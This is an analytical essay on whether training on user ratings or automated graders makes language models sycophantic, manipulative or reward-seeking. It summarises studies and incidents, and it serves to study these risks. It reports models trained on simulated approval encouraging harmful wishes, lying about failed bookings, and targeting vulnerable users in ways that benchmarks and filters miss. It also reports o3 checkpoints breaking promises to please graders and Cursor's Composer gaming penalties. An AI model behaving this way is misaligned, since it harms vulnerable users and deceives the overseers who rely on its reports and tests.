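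Even where sycophancy persists, user feedback may not be the cause, so a company that stopped using ratings could still have a sycophantic model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of open models. The base models, which had only been pre-trained, already gave in often when a user disputed a correct answer. Validation of users' feelings and choices rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. In every family, the final model was more sycophantic about users' opinions than the base model.

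It is also unclear whether users want more sycophancy than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people discuss decisions with GPT‑4o or the newer GPT‑5.2. Participants rated GPT‑5.2 as more useful and more enjoyable, and those who used it were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again. When the researchers instructed the models to be more sycophantic, ratings fell slightly. Companies may already have found roughly the level of sycophancy that users like, in which case A/B tests would tend to keep it there.

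People may want something different in personal conversations. In a blind comparison of 850 conversations run by the data company Surge AI, evaluators chose GPT‑4o 48% of the time and GPT‑5 43% of the time, and called the other 9% ties. Surge describes GPT‑4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT‑5 as "a polite professional." If the choices were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence that people preferred GPT‑4o. It is better evidence that an approval test wouldn't have clearly favored GPT‑5, the less sycophantic model.

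### The campaign to keep GPT‑4o

OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5 in August 2025, and many users objected that the new model was cold. Roytburg (2025) reports that the backlash forced the company to bring GPT‑4o back, and that Altman admitted botching the launch. Paying subscribers could select the old model again.

User complaints affected these releases through management decisions, with no reward model or KL penalty and no test of whether the people who complained were representative. In April, complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a sycophantic version within days. In August, they led it to restore a model that had scored as more sycophantic than its replacement in OpenAI's own tests. This kind of pressure can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on who is upset and how loudly they object.

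The campaign continued for months. Questions about GPT‑4o dominated a public session with Altman in October. He said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others, and he promised to keep it available to paying adults for now. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, roughly one for every 45,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Some of them were in romantic relationships with the chatbot or convinced that it had saved their lives.

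OpenAI's stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, while the Wall Street Journal article suggested hundreds of thousands, which is more plausible for a service of ChatGPT's size. The 0.1% figure understates demand because the model cost at least $20 a month and users had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat.

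People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI also acted because it found GPT‑4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then, a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The plaintiffs' lawyers credited the lawsuits with pushing the company to act.

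The campaign had some lasting influence on the models that replaced GPT‑4o. OpenAI said it had used lessons from the old model to improve the personality of newer ones, and it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let users choose a more affectionate chatbot without the company changing the default for everyone else.

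## Whether user feedback can produce extreme behavior

Extreme behavior here means seriously harmful or deceptive conduct that a model adopts because it earns approval. In the documented cases from live products, user feedback mostly changed a model's tone, as with Meta's extra farewells. The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew came closest to extreme behavior, but it combined several changes, so the effect of ratings alone is unclear. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with simulated users.

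### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained only to earn users' approval would learn to manipulate them. The experiments mostly used Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small open model that had already been safety-trained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 starting prompts for four settings.

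| Setting | Starting prompts | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 76,800 | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Booking tickets, hotels or restaurants | 12,800 | Hearing no mention of an error, although the booking tool always failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
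| Advice on actions | 25,600 | A good experience after trying something harmful | To play down the risks so that the user would try it |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round, the current model replied to 160 prompts from each subtopic, such as gambling or theft. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The simulated users were very bad at giving only occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down when asked to, so the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these labels with KTO and began the next round with the updated model. They stopped when the ratings stopped rising.

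Before training, the model gave almost no harmful replies except in some of its advice on actions, and it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

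This speed is surprising because KTO learns only from replies that the model produces. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this limit with a simulated policy that chose among 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and earned reward only for quality. The policy came to favor a trait that tended to accompany quality, but it could not acquire a trait that none of the responses had. A safety-trained model almost never recommends theft, so KTO might seem unable to reinforce that behavior.

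But replies can be more or less harmful. Some of the model's replies to the pharmacist would have been slightly more sympathetic to the plan than others. Rewarding those makes the typical reply more sympathetic, and the next round of training repeats the process from that new starting point. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that KTO is good at finding small changes that raise the ratings of harmless replies.

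The same thing happened with three Gemma‑2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that only trains the model to imitate the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one model or one algorithm. But all of these models are small and old by 2026 standards. A stronger model might be better both at recognizing that a reply is harmful and at working out what a particular user wants to hear.

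Williams and colleagues cite a separate 2024 study in which models trained on human annotators' feedback learned to convince them that wrong answers were right. The stakes in that study were much lower, but it suggests the effect isn't confined to simulated raters.

### Targeting 2% of users

The researchers at first assumed that every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement, which isn't realistic because many people who ask for help with an addiction would rate an honest answer higher. They therefore mixed two kinds of user. Gameable users can be led by harmful means to give positive feedback, and their profiles described them as, for example, gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users made their own decisions and gave harmful replies low ratings.

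Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of fading as gameable users became rarer. The way examples were selected may have contributed, because keeping only the top sixteenth can make any kind of conversation up to 16 times as common among the thumbs-up examples as in the traffic. The 2% of users could therefore supply as much as 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

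The model learned the harmful behavior even when users weren't described as gullible. In one follow-up test, the only difference between the groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the behavior faster than it had with the "gullible" description. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more cautious.

In another test, gameable users and other users sent the same opening messages, so the model had to distinguish them by their later messages. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Half of the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, so mistakes about who is gameable matter much less than they would if only 2% were.

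### What safety data, filters and benchmarks missed

Mixing examples from public safety datasets into the training data hardly helped. Even when they made up 75% of the data, the therapy model learned to encourage harmful wishes.

Filtering the training data worked better in some settings. GPT‑4o‑mini read each conversation and vetoed harmful ones so they couldn't become positive examples. The researchers tried several versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. These versions often reduced harmful behavior, but none worked best in every setting.

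In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, and the model instead learned to steer users away from booking. A user will eventually find out that a reservation doesn't exist, but may never realize that the chatbot discouraged a trip because its booking tool had failed.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful because it learned from borderline replies that the filter had judged acceptable. A filter with a fixed threshold keeps replies that score just below the threshold, and training will favor those replies if they earn the highest ratings.

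Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. With 2% gameable users, benchmark scores no longer differed from the original model's. In the therapy setting, adding safety data improved benchmark scores without reducing the harmful behavior, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was under control.

The benchmarks failed to detect the misbehavior because their questions didn't resemble the conversations in which the model had learned it. A language model that judged replies to the training prompts could detect open encouragement of harm, but it sometimes missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

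A company can run this kind of check on its own traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial auditing. Even with realistic traffic, the check requires a large sample. If a model gives harmful replies to 1% of the messages from gameable users, and those users send 2% of all messages, one reply in 5,000 is harmful. A person who reads 1,000 random replies has an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one. An automated judge that reads a million would encounter about 200. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, it will also produce about 1,000 false alarms, which a large company could manage to check.

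Reading the model's reasoning might not settle the matter either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. Training hadn't rewarded or even included such reasoning. The researchers also found passages in which the model planned to manipulate users, supposedly for the users' own benefit, but these traces may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

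### How the experiment differs from a live service

The simulated users supplied far more feedback than real ones do. Each conversation got a score, and one in eight ended up with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while only 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart. The prompts also covered a much narrower range of topics than a general chatbot's, which would mostly involve homework, emails and recipes. Every therapy conversation involved a problem such as drinking, theft or violence, so each round of training repeatedly tested how the model should respond to a harmful wish.

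User approval was also the only reward in the basic experiment. Meta combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which should discourage replies that please users by harming them. However, Meta used its safety reward model on a separate set of prompts, so the protection depended partly on whether what the language model learned from those prompts carried over to the prompts where P[Love] scored its replies. This is fairly similar to mixing in safety data, which did little in the simulations. Meta's safety violations rose by only about one percentage point when it added the reward for hearts.

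Williams and colleagues designed some of the settings to create an incentive for harm. The booking tool never worked, and users who took the chatbot's harmful advice had a good time afterward. Small language models, told to act like the users, gave the feedback. The researchers say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it happens.

Nobody reviewed the model between rounds, and the researchers reported results for the checkpoint with the highest user ratings. A company would usually test a new version before releasing it. But the GPT‑4o update passed its tests, and a model that behaves badly with only 2% of users would be harder to detect than one that flatters everyone.

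The simulations may have been too mild in one respect, because their conversations lasted only one or two turns, while a person can talk to a real chatbot for months. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The researchers attribute this to their weak method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

Running the experiment on real people would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues note that, as of 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimize for user feedback, including Chai's. This suggests that the optimization may have contributed, but those platforms also attract people who want an emotional relationship with a chatbot. Chai's published best-of-4 method could make any given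 reply at most four times as common, so the underlying chatbot must already have been giving harmful replies fairly often.

### Twenty ratings in a million messages

Users of a live service rate few messages, and gameable users give only a small share of those ratings. If gameable users send 2% of messages and users rate 0.1% of messages, a million messages yield 20 ratings from gameable users and a billion yield 20,000. Few of those ratings will concern a situation in which a harmful reply could earn approval. The table assumes that 1% do, and that the current model gives a harmful reply in one in 1,000 such situations. The last row represents about a month of ChatGPT's traffic at 3 billion messages a day.

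| Messages | Ratings from gameable users | Of these, in a risky situation | Of these, on a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 1 billion | 20,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 90 billion | 1.8 million | 18,000 | 18 |

A small service would almost never receive a positive rating from a gameable user for a harmful reply. Even ChatGPT would receive fewer than one such rating a day, and a filter could easily remove so few examples, or a safety reward could outweigh them.

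But a reward model can learn the direction of users' preferences without seeing a harmful reply. Suppose the 200 ratings in the second row are hearts, and half of the replies in those situations were slightly more validating than the other half. If users gave hearts to the validating replies three times as often, the split would be about 150 to 50, which is far too uneven to be chance. The reward model could then extrapolate and give an even higher score to a reply that validates the user more strongly. Reinforcement learning would then move the language model toward such replies in small steps, like those in the simulations.

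The size of the training set can matter more than the amount of traffic. Meta trained P[Love] on 100,000 loved replies. With the shares assumed here, about 2,000 would come from gameable users and 20 from risky situations, whether Meta sampled them from a day's traffic or a year's. Twenty hearts split 15 to 5 would be weak evidence. A company that trained on all its ratings, or deliberately sampled more emotional conversations, would have much more evidence. But even a small number of examples can matter. A few hundred mistaken labels made a WildReward model score refusals lower.

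Two of the assumed figures are especially uncertain. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of Claude's conversations, a sixth of the 2% assumed here. If only those users were gameable, every number in the table would fall to a sixth of its value. But vulnerable users aren't necessarily gameable, and users with no special vulnerability might reward a flattering falsehood. Claude's users gave above-average approval to conversations that could mislead them, so some real feedback rewards behavior it should discourage.

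The other uncertainty is how often gameable users leave ratings. Someone who depends on a chatbot may rate its messages much more often than someone who uses it to fix spreadsheets. If gameable users were ten times as likely as other users to rate a message, they would supply about 17% of all ratings instead of 2%, and a million messages would yield 200 relevant ratings.

### When targeting pays

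A reward model that can't distinguish gameable users from others will reflect the majority's ratings, however large the service is. A larger service collects more ratings from gameable users, but ratings from everyone else grow in proportion. Targeted harm increases reward only if something in the conversation reveals who is gameable, and that clue has to be very reliable because such users are rare.

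Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, there are 49 others for each one, so acting on a clue raises the average reward only if the clue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. In the test with identical opening messages, harmful replies were only 3.75 times as common with gameable users as with the others. At that ratio, with 2% gameable users, only about one in 14 of the model's harmful replies would have gone to a gameable user, and the other 13 would have lost it approval. Williams and colleagues expect that a model trained on such a population would become more selective.

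This protection is weaker when feedback records only enthusiasm. If a harmful reply raises a gameable user's chance of leaving a heart from 0.1% to 1%, and lowers everyone else's from 0.1% to zero, the gain is nine times the loss, so the clue has to be only about 5.4 times as common among gameable users as among others. A thumbs-down button increases the penalty for mistakes if offended users click it and the company trains on those clicks.

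Real conversations can contain good clues to a user's weaknesses, because people describe their worries and habits at length and chatbots with a memory feature can carry this information from one conversation to the next. Paid annotators reveal much less, since they usually judge replies to someone else's prompt and the model has no information about them. A model trained on their judgments can still learn to mislead annotators in general, but it can't easily tailor its replies to one person's weaknesses.

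The 2% figure doesn't apply to every kind of deception. In the booking setting, users couldn't see that the tool had failed, so nearly all of them would have approved of a false report of success. The more work an agent does that users can't see, the more people it can mislead this way. It doesn't help in such cases that gameable users are rare or hard to recognize.

### How training on automated graders compares

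User ratings are only one source of pressure in post-training. For coding and other agentic tasks, developers rely heavily on graders, which are automated programs or models that score each attempt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures whether this training teaches a model reward-seeking, which means doing what it believes the grader rewards even when developers or users want something else.

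The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used saved checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

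| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions. It usually kept its promise when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty but the leadership wanted the task done. A developer who tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have thought it trustworthy.

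The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the copies differed in beliefs about harmless matters such as which quotation marks the grader preferred. Sensitivity to graders rose during training, while sensitivity to other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt‑oss‑120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

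*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-hacking model scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, whether or not it has any concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well, and may behave as intended because it expects the grader to catch any cheating. The models trained on simulated users clearly learned reward hacking, but it is less clear that they learned to think about ratings, since their scratchpads mostly appealed to the user's well-being. The two o3 checkpoints, by contrast, reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal such reasoning.

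The result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on checkable problems. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but the failed replication is a reason not to treat reward-seeking as inevitable.

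### Why varied training may favor pleasing the grader

Work from December 2026 tries to explain when such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore one possible pressure, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

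Suppose each training environment has a trick that works only there, and each training step in that environment multiplies the trick's odds there by 1.5. A general strategy works in every environment, but each step multiplies its odds by only 1.05. If 1,000 steps are divided evenly among five environments, each trick gets 200 steps and gains more than the general strategy. With ten environments, each trick gets only 100 steps, and the general strategy gains more.

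In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to take over, and the required variety follows roughly a power law. The calculation above assumes the general strategy helps in every environment, but reward-seeking may not.

The same reasoning could apply to user feedback. A chatbot's conversations vary widely, and working out what the current user would like to hear could earn approval in most of them. A model that learned this general strategy from ordinary users might apply it to gameable users even if it had been trained on few of their ratings. The dilution calculation would then underestimate the risk. On the other hand, most users want correct and useful answers, so accuracy would usually help a model please them.

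### Whether ratings or graders push harder

A reward model trained on user ratings scores every response, just as graders do. The sparsity of the ratings therefore matters less than how reliably an extreme response earns a high score and what else is in the reward.

Automated graders usually make consistent mistakes. If a grader accepts a solution that only appears to pass its tests, it will accept the same trick every time, and training can reinforce that trick over thousands of attempts. Users, by contrast, disagree with one another, many dislike being deceived, and some complain publicly. Developers also tend to combine user ratings with other rewards and a KL penalty, whereas some training recipes for checkable problems drop the penalty.

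On present evidence, automated graders push harder toward extreme behavior than user ratings do, at least in agentic work. Højmark and colleagues found a large effect in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, while the comparable evidence for user ratings comes from small models and simulated users. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training and the researchers had deliberately changed the models' beliefs, whereas the live products trained on ratings had several layers of protection. Breaking a promise in a coding test is also less serious than encouraging someone to steal medication.

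The two sources of pressure also endanger different people. A coding grader has no addiction or loneliness to exploit, so the typical result is cheating or a false claim of success. User feedback can reward a model for exploiting a person's weaknesses, and the victims may be too few to affect any average. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model could rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments.

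Pressure from graders and pressure from user ratings could reinforce each other in agents that work for real users. An agent that has learned from graders to make unfinished work look finished could earn good ratings from customers who can't inspect it. Cursor's Composer learned to avoid penalties by making broken tool calls and asking needless questions. These are mild examples, and users could at least see the questions. A false report of success would be harder for users to notice, and their ratings would strengthen the behavior until the missing work caused a problem.
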